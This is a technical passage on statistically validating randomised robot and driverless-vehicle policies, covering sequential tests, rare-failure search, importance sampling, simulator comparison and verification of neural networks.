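If the plan requires 2,995 clean runs and the robot fails at run 2,000, a frustrated tester may blame bad luck and start again without changing the robot. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, so it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The final report would show 2,995 clean runs, but the 95% confidence stated in it would be invalid.

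Checking a fixed-size test repeatedly as the results come in raises its error rate, because each look is another chance for a false positive. A test with a 5% error rate keeps that rate only if the tester applies it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated that testing at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises the error rate to about 14%, and ten such looks raise it to about 19%.

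A sequential test accounts in advance for repeated checks of the results. The classic one, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two hypotheses after every run. Suppose the operator would accept a patrol robot that fails in 0.05% of encounters but wants to reject one that fails in 0.2%. The tester starts with a likelihood ratio of 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.2 / 0.05 = 4, and each pass multiplies it by 99.8 / 99.95, or about 0.9985. The tester rejects the robot if the ratio reaches 19 or more and accepts it if the ratio falls to 1/19 or less. These limits keep the chance of rejecting a robot with the lower failure rate, and the chance of accepting one with the higher rate, at about 5% each.

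A robot that never fails passes after 1,961 runs, and each failure adds about 923 to that number. Three failures in quick succession bring the ratio to 64 and end the test. A robot whose true failure rate is 0.05% needs about 3,300 runs on average, compared with about 5,300 for a fixed-size test with similar error rates. If the robot's failure rate lies between the two hypotheses, the test can take longer and may end either way, so the operator should set the hypotheses at failure rates where a wrong decision would matter.

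### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking applies these calculations to simulated runs. The tester writes a rule, for instance in signal temporal logic, simulates many randomly drawn runs, uses a program to check each run against the rule, and computes how strongly the results support a claim about the probability of a violation. The method does not need access to the policy's internals, so it works for a large neural network. It also works for policies that choose at random, because each run includes the policy's own random choices.

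The number of runs needed depends on the claim. Showing with 99% confidence that violations occur in at most 1% of runs takes 459 runs, if none of them violates the rule. Estimating the violation rate to within one percentage point with the same confidence takes 26,492 runs, by a standard formula that assumes nothing about the rate.

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) describes using such a check while training two policies, one to balance a pole on a moving cart and the other to fly a small drone. Each policy began with a modest region of starting conditions that the researchers had certified mathematically from a simplified model. They trained the policy, checked it on random simulated runs with a 1% limit on violations and 99% confidence, added any failing scenarios to the training set and tried again. When a policy passed,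 they enlarged the region. The final regions were 6.14 times the certified size for the cart and 224 times for the drone.

They then checked policies that other methods had trained. In this table, the violation rates are for the original region, then the enlarged one:

| Policy | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with statistical checks | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Standard reinforcement learning (SAC) | 13.66% → 20.20% | 8.58% → 18.69% |
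| SAC with a stability reward | 2.57% → 7.20% | 5.26% → 14.95% |
| SAC with penalties for violations | 2.55% → 7.06% | 47.62% → 54.05% |
| SAC correcting a conventional controller | 4.97% → 8.35% | 14.60% → 40.65% |

The observed violation rate of 0% supports only the claim that the true rate is "at most 1%". At a rate of 1%, the patrol robot, which has 20 encounters a round, would commit a violation about once every five rounds. The claim also applies only to simulated runs with starting conditions spread evenly over the region, and real use may differ. Both drone policies from the first training stage had passed the check on the original region, but neither could complete its course in a more detailed simulator.

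Curcio and colleagues restart the check from scratch after every repair, and state that the guarantee applies only to the policy that finally passes. They are right to discard the old runs, because the repaired policy is a different one, trained on the failures of the last. But the more repairs there are, the more likely it is that a policy that should fail will pass by luck. If 20 successive policies each had a violation rate just above 1%, the chance that at least one of them would pass could be as high as 18%. To prevent this, a tester can allow a 0.5% chance of wrongly passing a policy on the first attempt and halve it each time, so that the total never exceeds 1%. Each further attempt then needs only about 69 more clean runs than the one before.

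The policies in this study were deterministic, so all the variation came from starting conditions and disturbances. A tester can check the patrol robot in the same way if each run uses a new scenario and a fresh random draw of the robot's actions.

### Telling two policies apart

Developers more often ask whether a new policy is better than the old one, and answering that takes more runs than most of them expect. Gao and colleagues calculate that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy, with a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none and a 20% chance of missing a real one. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials, so telling 60% from 65% takes about 1,470 of each policy.

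Few experiments come close. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 stated how many trials a reported rate was based on. It proposes a protocol of about 100 runs per rate, for a margin of about 10 percentage points either way. At a success rate near 50%, *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks, gives a similar margin for 100 runs and about 30 points for 10 runs. Ten runs per task can still give a useful average over all the tasks, but a developer can learn very little from them about any one task. The ten repeats of the GR00T experiment show how misleading a single small sample can be.

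*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test for this problem, called STEP. The tester chooses an error limit and a maximum number of trials, then runs the two policies in pairs. After each pair, the test either declares one policy better or continues, based only on how many successes each has had so far. A computer calculates before the experiment which success counts justify stopping. It spreads the permitted error evenly over all the possible stopping points and makes the set of counts that justify stopping as large as that allocation allows. If the trials reach the maximum without enough evidence, the test ends with no decision.

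In a simulation with no real difference between the policies, Snyder and colleagues confirmed that STEP stayed within its 5% limit, while a well-known fixed-size test, applied after every trial, exceeded it. They then applied STEP to robot experiments, with an error limit of 5% on hardware and 1% in simulation:

| Task | Success rates compared | Trials run per policy | Trials STEP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
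| Fold a towel (hardware) | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Put a carrot on a plate (hardware) | 59% and 68% | 100 | no decision |
| Put an aubergine in a basket (simulation) | 40% and 56.4% | 500 | 131 |
| Stack a cube (simulation) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

In the carrot task, one policy was tested under two levels of clutter. Snyder and colleagues estimate that an evaluation would need to allow for about 500 trials to confirm a difference of the size observed between the two levels, roughly ten times the number in most robotics papers.

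The paper's headline figure, up to 32% fewer trials, compares STEP with an earlier sequential method. Over three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, the earlier method 578, and the fixed plan 1,500, so most of the reduction from the fixed plan came from testing sequentially. STEP also assumes independent trials. The towel experiment used each of five starting positions ten times, so its result is best read as a comparison over those five positions.

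A later paper extends the approach to graded scores. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, propose N-SCORE, which works like a series of bets. The tester starts with an evidence score of 1. After each pair of trials, with results r₀ for the old policy and r₁ for the new one, both between 0 and 1, the tester multiplies the score by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where ξ is a stake between 0 and 1, chosen before seeing the pair. If the new policy is no better, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A tester can therefore look after every pair, stop at 20 and keep the error at 5%. With a stake of 0.5 and results that are only pass or fail, eight pairs in which only the new policy succeeds are enough if the old policy never wins one, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6.

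On existing data from five simulated tasks, N-SCORE with partial credit for completed subtasks needed 598 trials in total, compared with 1,280 for STEP on pass-or-fail results and 2,000 for the fixed plan. On five hardware tasks, N-SCORE needed 286 trials, STEP 376 and the fixed plan 500. Most of the gain over STEP came from partial credit, since an older betting method did about as well with the same scores (604 trials in simulation and 260 on hardware). On pass-or-fail results alone, STEP was still the faster test.

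With partial credit, however, a patrol robot that completes more of its round but hits a guard slightly more often could have the better average score, so the tester should keep a separate pass-or-fail count for the requirement that nobody gets hurt. The paper's method limits the probability that the test declares a new policy better when it is not. The paper instead states this guarantee as a limit on the probability that the new policy is no better once the test has declared it better, and the two probabilities can differ widely if most new policies bring no improvement.

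### Failure rates too low to test

The patrol robot's operator set a limit of one injury in 100,000 nights. Supporting that limit with 95% confidence takes about 299,600 nights without an injury, which is 820 years for one robot and 41 years for a fleet of 20. Testers can replay more nights in simulation, but the result then depends on how accurately the simulator models the site.

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before robots learned from data. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software that may fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours of operation. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours of testing without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 34 years on 10,000. They also rejected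 a popular alternative to such testing, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote on each output. The very low failure rate claimed for such a system depends on the versions failing independently, and testing that assumption at such low rates would take as long as testing the failure rate itself.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that someone who starts with no particular opinion about a system and watches it run for t hours without a failure should give it only about an even chance of running another t hours without one. For the patrol robot, 3,000 clean encounters would justify only about 50% confidence that the next 3,000 will all be clean. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as good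 development practice and experience with earlier products, and judged it too weak to close a gap of many orders of magnitude.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the statistics to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, and showing that it is 20% lower than the human rate takes about 11 billion. Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so showing that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than the human rate takes 3.9 million miles without an injury.

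### What driverless fleets have driven since

In 2016, even 275 million miles, the smallest of the mileages needed to assess deaths, looked out of reach. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reported in its *Safety Impact Hub* that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025, about 31 million of them in the previous three months. At that pace the fleet would pass 275 million miles around the end of 2026, or sooner if it grew.

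Reaching the mileage would not be enough to meet Kalra and Paddock's condition. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo taxi, and one person died. The taxi didn't cause the crash, but the human death rate includes people killed in crashes that somebody else caused, so the comparison should include this death. With one death, the exact bound requires 435 million miles, and with two it requires 578 million. The bound also assumes a fixed system, but Waymo has changed its software, vehicles and cities.

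The mileage is already informative about outcomes less severe than death. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Waymo, compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. This is strong evidence about serious injuries, but it can be used to estimate the reduction in deaths only if deaths fall in roughly the same proportion.

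Few robots will ever have such a record. A fleet of 20 patrol robots completes 7,300 robot-nights a year, about 2.4% of the number its operator's limit requires.

### What prior evidence has to be worth

All these calculations assume that nothing is known about the patrol robot before testing. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) object that analyses such as Kalra and Paddock's leave out what engineers already know. A speed limit, a soft bumper or a mathematical proof may give good reason to expect few injuries. Bayesian inference can combine such knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few engineers can justify one, and a prior chosen for convenience can determine the conclusion without anyone noticing.

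Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) set out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, asks for much less. Suppose the patrol robot's engineers can defend a single statement, that they are 90% confident the injury risk is at most one in a million per night. Call this confidence θ and this risk ε, and let p be the operator's limit of one in 100,000. Many priors agree with the statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. That prior puts probability θ at exactly ε, the worst risk the statement allows, and the rest just above p, where an unsafe robot would be hardest to detect. After n nights without an injury, the confidence that the risk is at most p is then at least

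θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

A year with 20 robots raises the 90% to only 90.6%. To reach 95%, the fleet needs the following number of clean nights:

| Confidence before testing that the risk is at most one in a million | Clean nights needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 327,000 |
| 80% | about 173,000 |
| 90% | about 83,000 |
| 94% | about 21,400 |

With a prior confidence of 50%, the fleet needs slightly more nights of testing than under the zero-failure bound, but the operator gets a probability that this robot meets its limit, which the zero-failure bound can't provide. The prior saves a lot of testing only when it is already close to the required confidence, and even at 94% the 20 robots need almost three years.

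The engineers then have to justify their 94% confidence, which is hard to check. If they had developed their last 50 products through the same process, and 47 had turned out to be that safe, the record would support it, but hardly any robot maker has such a history. A proof can give stronger support, as long as the 94% also allows for errors in its assumptions, such as a person moving faster than the proof assumes. They must also leave the test nights out of the prior, or they would count the same evidence twice.

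## Searching for rare failures

Rare failures take a long time to turn up in random runs. A tester who can simulate the patrol robot can search for them instead, using the results of earlier runs to steer later ones towards failure. This usually finds failures much faster, but the runs no longer match the mix of encounters at the site, so the share of runs that fail is not the robot's failure rate.

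### Finding a failure and measuring a rate

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) distinguishes three tasks: finding any input that makes a system fail (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Suppose a search finds that the patrol robot hits a cyclist who rides out of headlight glare. The developer can start on a repair immediately, but the operator still doesn't know whether to expect this collision once a week or once in a thousand years, because the search deliberately combined the glare and the cyclist.

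A search that finds no failures doesn't let a tester claim any failure rate, because the search chooses each run based on earlier ones and may have spent 9,000 of its 10,000 runs around one harmless junction. If the 10,000 runs were instead drawn at random from the site's mix of situations and none failed, the tester could claim a failure rate below about 0.03%.

The search may also be badly tuned. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial truck's driving software in simulation and tuned a search for collisions. With the same truck and scenario, the search caused a collision in 96% of its runs at one learning rate, but in only 3% at a rate about three times higher or six times lower.

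A tester can check a search by planting known faults. If the developer puts 20 different faults into copies of the patrol robot's software and the search finds 18 of them, then finding none in the real software is some evidence that it has few faults. This result doesn't give a failure rate, and the real faults may be harder to find than the planted ones.

### Following the margin downhill

Falsification usually follows a run's satisfaction margin. The tester decides what the search may vary, runs a scenario and computes the margin. An optimiser then proposes a change that should lower the margin, and the loop continues until the margin falls below zero or the time runs out. Suppose the patrol robot must stay at least 1 metre from people, and the search may vary when a cyclist sets off:

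| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist sets off after (seconds) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Margin (metres) | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The margin falls quickly between 0 and 3 seconds and more slowly by 6, so the lowest point probably lies in between, and the fourth run produces a violation. Recording only whether each run passed would not have guided the search, because the first three runs all passed.

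An optimiser can also get stuck. If the margin dips to 0.3 metres at 5 seconds and drops below zero only at 40 seconds, every small change from 5 seconds increases the margin, so the search may never reach 40. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) therefore favours methods that can escape such dips, for example by combining a wide search with a local one. The survey also warns that a margin can change abruptly and that quantities with large numerical values can dominate it, so a tester may have to rescale speeds and distances before combining them.

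If the search can choose one of ten disturbances each second, a one-minute run has 10^60 possible sequences. Path-planning methods build a tree of partial runs and extend the promising ones, but they generally need a simulator that can return to a saved state, and they handle randomness poorly. Reinforcement learning produces a rule that picks the next disturbance based on the current state. It handles randomness, and many of its methods need only a simulator that can restart and step forward. However, it can take many runs, and training can be unstable.

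### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for likely failures. A learning program, the adversary, picks a disturbance at each step, such as an error in the robot's estimate of where a cyclist is. In the version that Warner and colleagues used, the adversary receives

- log p(a) for each disturbance a, where p(a) measures how likely that disturbance is in operation,
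- −α − c × d if the run ends without a collision, where d is the closest distance reached and α and c are constants that the tester sets,
- 0 if the run ends in a collision.

The penalty for a run without a collision shrinks as the vehicles get closer, which steers the adversary towards failures. The logarithms steer it towards likely failures, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose two series of three disturbances both cause a collision. If each disturbance in the first has a probability of 0.1, the series has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and its logarithms add up to −6.9. If the disturbances in the second have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, the series has a probability of 1 in 400 and its logarithms add up to −6.0, so the adversary learns to choose the second.

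*Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, 2021) describes the original form, in which the adversary chooses only the seed for each step's random draws. The result of a search is then a list of seeds that replays the failure exactly. The tester needs no access to the tested system's internals, but the simulator has to output each step's probability.

Warner and colleagues tested the truck's planner on a manoeuvre in which another vehicle cuts in front of it, and put errors into the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They compared three ways of choosing the errors:

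| Method | Runs | Share with a collision | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 2,000 | 0% | not comparable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Diffusion-based sampling trains a model to generate series of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains on those and repeats. It caused far fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, but its collisions came from much more probable errors and were more varied, whereas adaptive stress testing tended to repeat one pattern. The probabilities of the errors are only roughly comparable, because the log-probabilities are summed only up to the collision and the runs may differ in length.

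The 94.6% measures how good the adversary had become at causing collisions, not how often the truck would crash. The 2,000 random runs do support a crash rate below about 0.15% for this manoeuvre and this model of sensor error. Warner and colleagues chose the model as an upper limit on permitted error instead of measuring a real sensor. The error's standard deviation along the road is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, or 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead.

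Developers also need to know what caused each failure. In four of nine collisions found with diffusion-based sampling, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. Common patterns are more useful to a developer than a list of separate crashes, and the same team found three groups among 300 failures from adaptive stress testing. In these groups, errors along the road mattered more than errors across it.

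### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method searches for failures by repeatedly refitting a probability distribution over test settings. As Moss describes it, the tester draws a batch of settings from a broad distribution, runs them, fits a new distribution to the small share that came closest to failure (the elite), and draws the next batch from that new distribution. For the patrol robot, the tester might draw 100 starting times for the cyclist from a distribution with a mean of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of 4. If the ten most dangerous have a mean of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 1.1, the next 100 will mostly fall between 3 and 7.5 seconds.

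The method is quick and simple, but it can converge on the wrong place. Moss tested it on an artificial landscape with 49 overlapping dips and allowed 100 evaluations. When the search began about 71 units from the deepest point, it finished 139 units away on average. A variant that also fitted a fast approximate model to the evaluated points finished 18 units away. The variant took about 12 seconds instead of 0.05, a small addition if each real simulation takes minutes.

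### Turning failures into a rate

Importance sampling estimates a failure rate from tests that make rare events common. Each run gets a weight w = p / q, where p is the probability of that kind of run on the site and q is its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failed runs' weights divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose a cyclist rides out of headlight glare in 1% of the patrol robot's encounters, and the tester makes this happen in half of the simulated ones. A glare run then has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and any other run has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. (The textbook chapter *Stochastic Simulation* gets the same weights for a fire with a 1% probability.) If the robot fails in 250 of 5,000 glare runs and in none of 5,000 others, the estimate is

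250 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 0.05%.

The standard error is about 6% of that value. Random runs from the site's mix would need about 510,000 runs to be as precise.

Suppose the real site also has floodlit puddles in 0.2% of encounters, and the robot fails in half of those. The puddles add 0.1%, so the true failure rate is 0.15%. If the simulator has no puddles, the tester still gets 0.05%, a third of the true rate, and the same small standard error makes that estimate look reliable. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states that the test distribution must include every region where failures can occur, and this test doesn't meet that condition.

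Giving puddles a tiny probability in simulation satisfies the condition but hardly helps. If puddles appear in 1 of 100,000 simulated encounters, each puddle run has a weight of 0.002 / 0.00001 = 200. In about 95% of experiments with 10,000 runs, no puddle failure occurs and the estimate stays close to 0.05%. In the rest, each puddle failure adds 2 percentage points. The estimate is right on average over many experiments, but a single experiment will almost certainly give a badly wrong answer.

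Testers can look for very large weights, which are a sign of a bad test distribution, but a failure that never occurs in the test runs produces no weight. Drawing a tenth of the runs from the site's own mix is safer, and it stops any weight from exceeding 10. If the simulator includes puddles, those 1,000 runs have about a 63% chance of including at least one puddle failure.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, measured this kind of error on a simulated pendulum that can fall to the left or the right. Ten million random runs put its failure probability at about 2 in 100,000. They then gave each method 50,000 runs and repeated the experiment ten times:

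| Method | Average error in the estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | −39% | ±99 points |
| Cross-entropy method | −54% | ±5 |
| Delecki and colleagues' method | −4% | ±6 |

The estimates from the random runs varied too much for any one of them to be trusted. The cross-entropy method gave nearly the same estimate every time, but that estimate was about half the true value because the method had learned to push the pendulum over in only one direction. Getting the same estimate repeatedly is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

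Delecki and colleagues' method chooses each disturbance according to the current state, so it can push the pendulum in whichever direction it is leaning. The weight of a run is the product of p / q over all its steps, so it can become very small. For example, if a search doubles the probability of each of 20 disturbances, a run that contains them all has a weight of about one millionth.

### Faster testing of driverless cars

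The best-known application of importance sampling to driving is a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Feng and colleagues. They trained simulated background vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. Most moments in traffic are uneventful, so they removed these from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They then tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, with simulated traffic around it, and reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At that rate, the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock called for would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000. But those miles would be driven in simulated traffic, so the saving depends on how accurately the simulation models real traffic.

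Liu, who worked on the *Nature* paper with Feng, has since developed the approach into a proposal for independent testing. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine a set of known scenarios, similar to a driving test for people, with an estimate of the crash rate in simulated traffic. They consider a rate necessary because cars that rely on deep learning don't always behave the same way. They also cite a finding that over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A search limited to extreme scenes could therefore miss most crashes.

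*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) searches over the complete paths of other road users and penalises those that stray from normal traffic, to keep the search realistic. It criticises earlier falsification methods for relying on a few hand-picked variables, and rare-event methods for assuming overly simple random models. The penalty makes a failure more believable, but to estimate a failure rate, a tester still has to know how probable each path is.

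### Searching over the robot's own choices

A search can also vary the patrol robot's random draws. In Delecki and colleagues' formulation, a disturbance can affect what the system senses, how the world responds or which action the system chooses. A tester can search over scenarios while the robot chooses freely, over the robot's choices in one scenario, or over both at once. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) searches over both by treating the environment and the resulting run as one joint distribution. It scores each combination of environment and run, and samples high-scoring combinations more often. This makes failures more frequent only if they tend to score higher than safe runs.

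A badly chosen score can lead the search away from failures. Suppose the tester searches over scenarios and scores each by its margin, averaged over the robot's draws:

| Action | Probability | Margin with a forklift behind | Margin in a narrow lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass left | 0.50 | 2.0 m | 0.5 m |
| pass right | 0.30 | 1.8 m | 0.5 m |
| wait | 0.15 | 1.5 m | 0.5 m |
| turn back | 0.05 | −0.8 m | 0.5 m |
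| average | | 1.73 m | 0.50 m |

A search that minimises the average margin will concentrate on the narrow lane, where the robot never fails, and pass over the forklift scenario, where it fails 5% of the time. The tester should instead make the robot take each action in turn and score the scenario by the lowest of the four margins.

Fitting a normal distribution to the margins can underestimate the probability of failure. Quindlen (2018), in *Data-Driven Methods for Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, models the margins from repeated runs at one setting as a normal distribution, which a tester can use to calculate the probability of passing. In the forklift scenario, a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the actual margins would give a failure probability of about 0.2%. The true probability is 5%, and the estimate is wrong because the margins fall into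 separate groups, one for each action. Quindlen's other version, which works directly with passes and failures, suits such a robot better.

A search over the robot's random choices can find failures that are too unlikely to matter. If the search can set these choices freely, it might make the patrol robot turn back at 20 junctions in a row and hit a wall, but the robot would do this only about once in 10^26 rounds. Another search might find that a single turn back in front of a forklift causes a collision. The robot turns back about once per round, so this failure deserves immediate attention. Both appear in a log as "collision found", so testers need the probability of each to tell them apart.

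That probability has to cover every series of draws that leads to the failure. Any exact series of 20 choices is improbable, including harmless ones. Even the most likely one, 20 passes on the left, has a probability of about one in a million. If the failure requires only two turns back, at junctions 19 and 20, the other 18 choices don't matter and the probability is 1 in 400. A tester can find out which choices matter by changing one at a time and replaying the run. If the failure also requires a cyclist who is present in 1 of 50 such rounds, it happens in about 1 round in 20,000.

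### Opponents who choose the situation

Intruders choose situations deliberately, so weighting a failure by how often its situation normally occurs would make an attack look far too unlikely. But they usually can't control which action the robot randomly selects. The tester should therefore search for the worst situation an intruder could create, let the robot select actions with their usual probabilities, and report how often it fails there.

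Small changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave et al., 2020) showed that an opponent can cause similar mistakes just by how it moves. Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against fixed, already trained players in simulated two-player robot games. In one game, a humanoid runner had to get past a blocker. The trained blocker won 86% of the time, largely by lying on the ground in odd postures that made the runner fall over. Training such an opponent took less than 3% as many steps as training the players had. The runner did much better when it couldn't see the blocker's position, so it had been failing because of what it saw and not because of physical contact.

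Robot policies that start from camera images have the same weakness. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, placed a small, specially designed coloured patch in a robot arm's view, and success rates in simulated tasks fell by up to 100%. This worst-case result needs to be compared with the effect of a plain patch of the same size, which may also block something important. Ordinary changes can also greatly reduce success. Fei and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, report that success fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to conditions such as the camera's position or the arm's starting pose. A validator who finds that a patch stops a robot should first check whether moving the camera by a few centimetres does the same.

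The 2026 truck experiment is a useful comparison because adaptive stress testing is in effect a learned opponent that controls the truck's sensor errors. It succeeded in 94.6% of runs against a planner that chooses among paths by a hierarchy of rules, so hand-written planning rules don't protect against corrupted inputs. However, this opponent is stronger than an attacker who can only put up a poster, because it can adjust a sensor's error at every step.

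An attack on the patrol robot can succeed without causing a forbidden action. If something in view raises the probability of waiting from 15% to 95%, every action is still acceptable, but the robot stands at the junction while the intruder climbs the fence. The tester should therefore measure how far an attack can shift the action probabilities, as well as how many collisions it causes. An attack that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts, so a report should state how many attempts the opponent can make. It should also state what the opponent knows about the robot.

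### Comparing the simulator with real runs

Searches depend heavily on their simulator, because an optimiser that looks for low margins will also find places where the simulator is wrong. *TeraSim* (2025), a driving simulator, makes the related point that an estimated crash rate is reliable only if the simulated traffic represents real traffic. The most direct check is to run the same scenarios in both. Suppose the patrol robot's testers do this with 200 scenarios, using soft dummies for people:

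| | Passed on site | Failed on site |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 176 | 12 |
| Failed in simulation | 8 | 4 |

The simulation caught only 4 of the 16 failures that occurred on site, even though the failure rates were similar (6% in simulation and 8% on site) and the two results agreed in 90% of scenarios. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the share caught, 25%, runs from about 7% to 52%. Of the 12 failures in simulation, 8 did not occur on site. Testers need real runs that the simulator did not select, because repeating only the simulated failures on site would reveal the false alarms but none of the misses.

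Some disagreement between the simulator and the real robot comes from the robot's own randomness. When Cowling ran the same network twice in each layout on a real arm, 40 of 120 results changed. A simulator with exactly the right success rate for each layout would have disagreed with the real arm about as often. Forcing the same actions in simulation and on site removes this source of disagreement, so any that remains is more likely to come from errors in the simulator.

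Paired runs can also correct a simulated failure rate. In the simplest version, the tester measures the failure rate over thousands of simulated scenarios, then adds the difference between the real and simulated failure rates in the pairs. If the robot fails in 5.5% of 10,000 simulated scenarios, adding the 2-point difference from the table gives 7.5%. The standard error of this estimate is about 2.2 points, worse than the 1.9 points from the 200 real runs alone, because the real and simulated results differ in too many pairs. If they differed in 4 pairs instead of 20, the standard error would be about 1 point. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses a more refined correction of this kind and reports that it reduced the number of hardware tests needed by 20 to 25%.

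A developer who only wants to choose the best of several policies can use a simulator that gets their success rates wrong but ranks them correctly. Even some ranking errors matter little. Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 88% and 60% of real runs, and in 70%, 74% and 40% of simulated ones. The simulated rates are 18 points too low on average, and the top two policies are in the wrong order, but the policy that does best in simulation has a real success rate only 2 points below the highest. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure that weights ranking errors by the difference in real success. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference between that policy and any other that the simulator puts in the wrong order with it, and then averages over the policies. Here the result is (2 + 2 + 0) / 3, or about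 1.3 points. Good rank agreement on success is weak evidence that a simulator predicts rare collisions well, because they hardly affect a success rate.

Learned world models, which predict the next camera images from the robot's actions, need the same checks and some extra ones. The patrol robot's logs contain few turns back and perhaps no collisions, so a model trained on them may show the robot safely passing a cyclist it would really hit. The testers can force rare actions on site, using dummies, and compare the measured distances with the predicted ones.

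Real tests of dangerous scenarios can damage the robot, so their order matters. Quindlen's method applies a simulator's predictions to real experiments and chooses the next experiments to learn about the system with few failures. Testers of the patrol robot could start with scenarios where simulation predicts large margins and move towards smaller ones only while the real margins stay close to the predictions.

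## Proving properties of a policy that chooses at random

A failure may exist even if a search finds none. A mathematical proof can settle the question for every input in a stated region, including inputs that no tester has thought of, but it requires a precise description of the policy and the environment. The patrol robot's validator may want to prove that no single decision selects a forbidden action, or that the probability of touching a person during a whole crossing stays below a limit.

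### One decision, for every input in a region

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) uses the term step-wise verification for proofs about a single decision. A program called the verifier takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a description of the forbidden outputs, and determines whether any input in the region produces a forbidden output. In the survey's example, a robot's laser scan shows an obstacle straight ahead. The region contains that scan and every scan within a set noise limit of it, and the network must never give "forward" the highest score for any scan in the region.

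Some verifiers translate the network into a list of constraints and look for an input that breaks the rule. If they find one, the developer has a concrete failure to repair. Others compute limits on the outputs for the whole region at once. In a toy version of the patrol robot, one input x between 0 and 1 describes how close a forklift is behind it. The network computes h₁ = max(x, 0) and h₂ = max(1 − x, 0), and "wait" outscores "turn back" by h₁ + h₂ − 0.4. This lead is 0.6 for every x. A verifier that bounds each neuron separately puts both h₁ and h₂ between 0 and 1, and therefore the lead between −0.4 and 1.6, so it can't rule out turning back. If it splits the region at x = 0.5, it puts the lead between 0.1 and 1.1 in each half, which proves that "wait" always scores higher.

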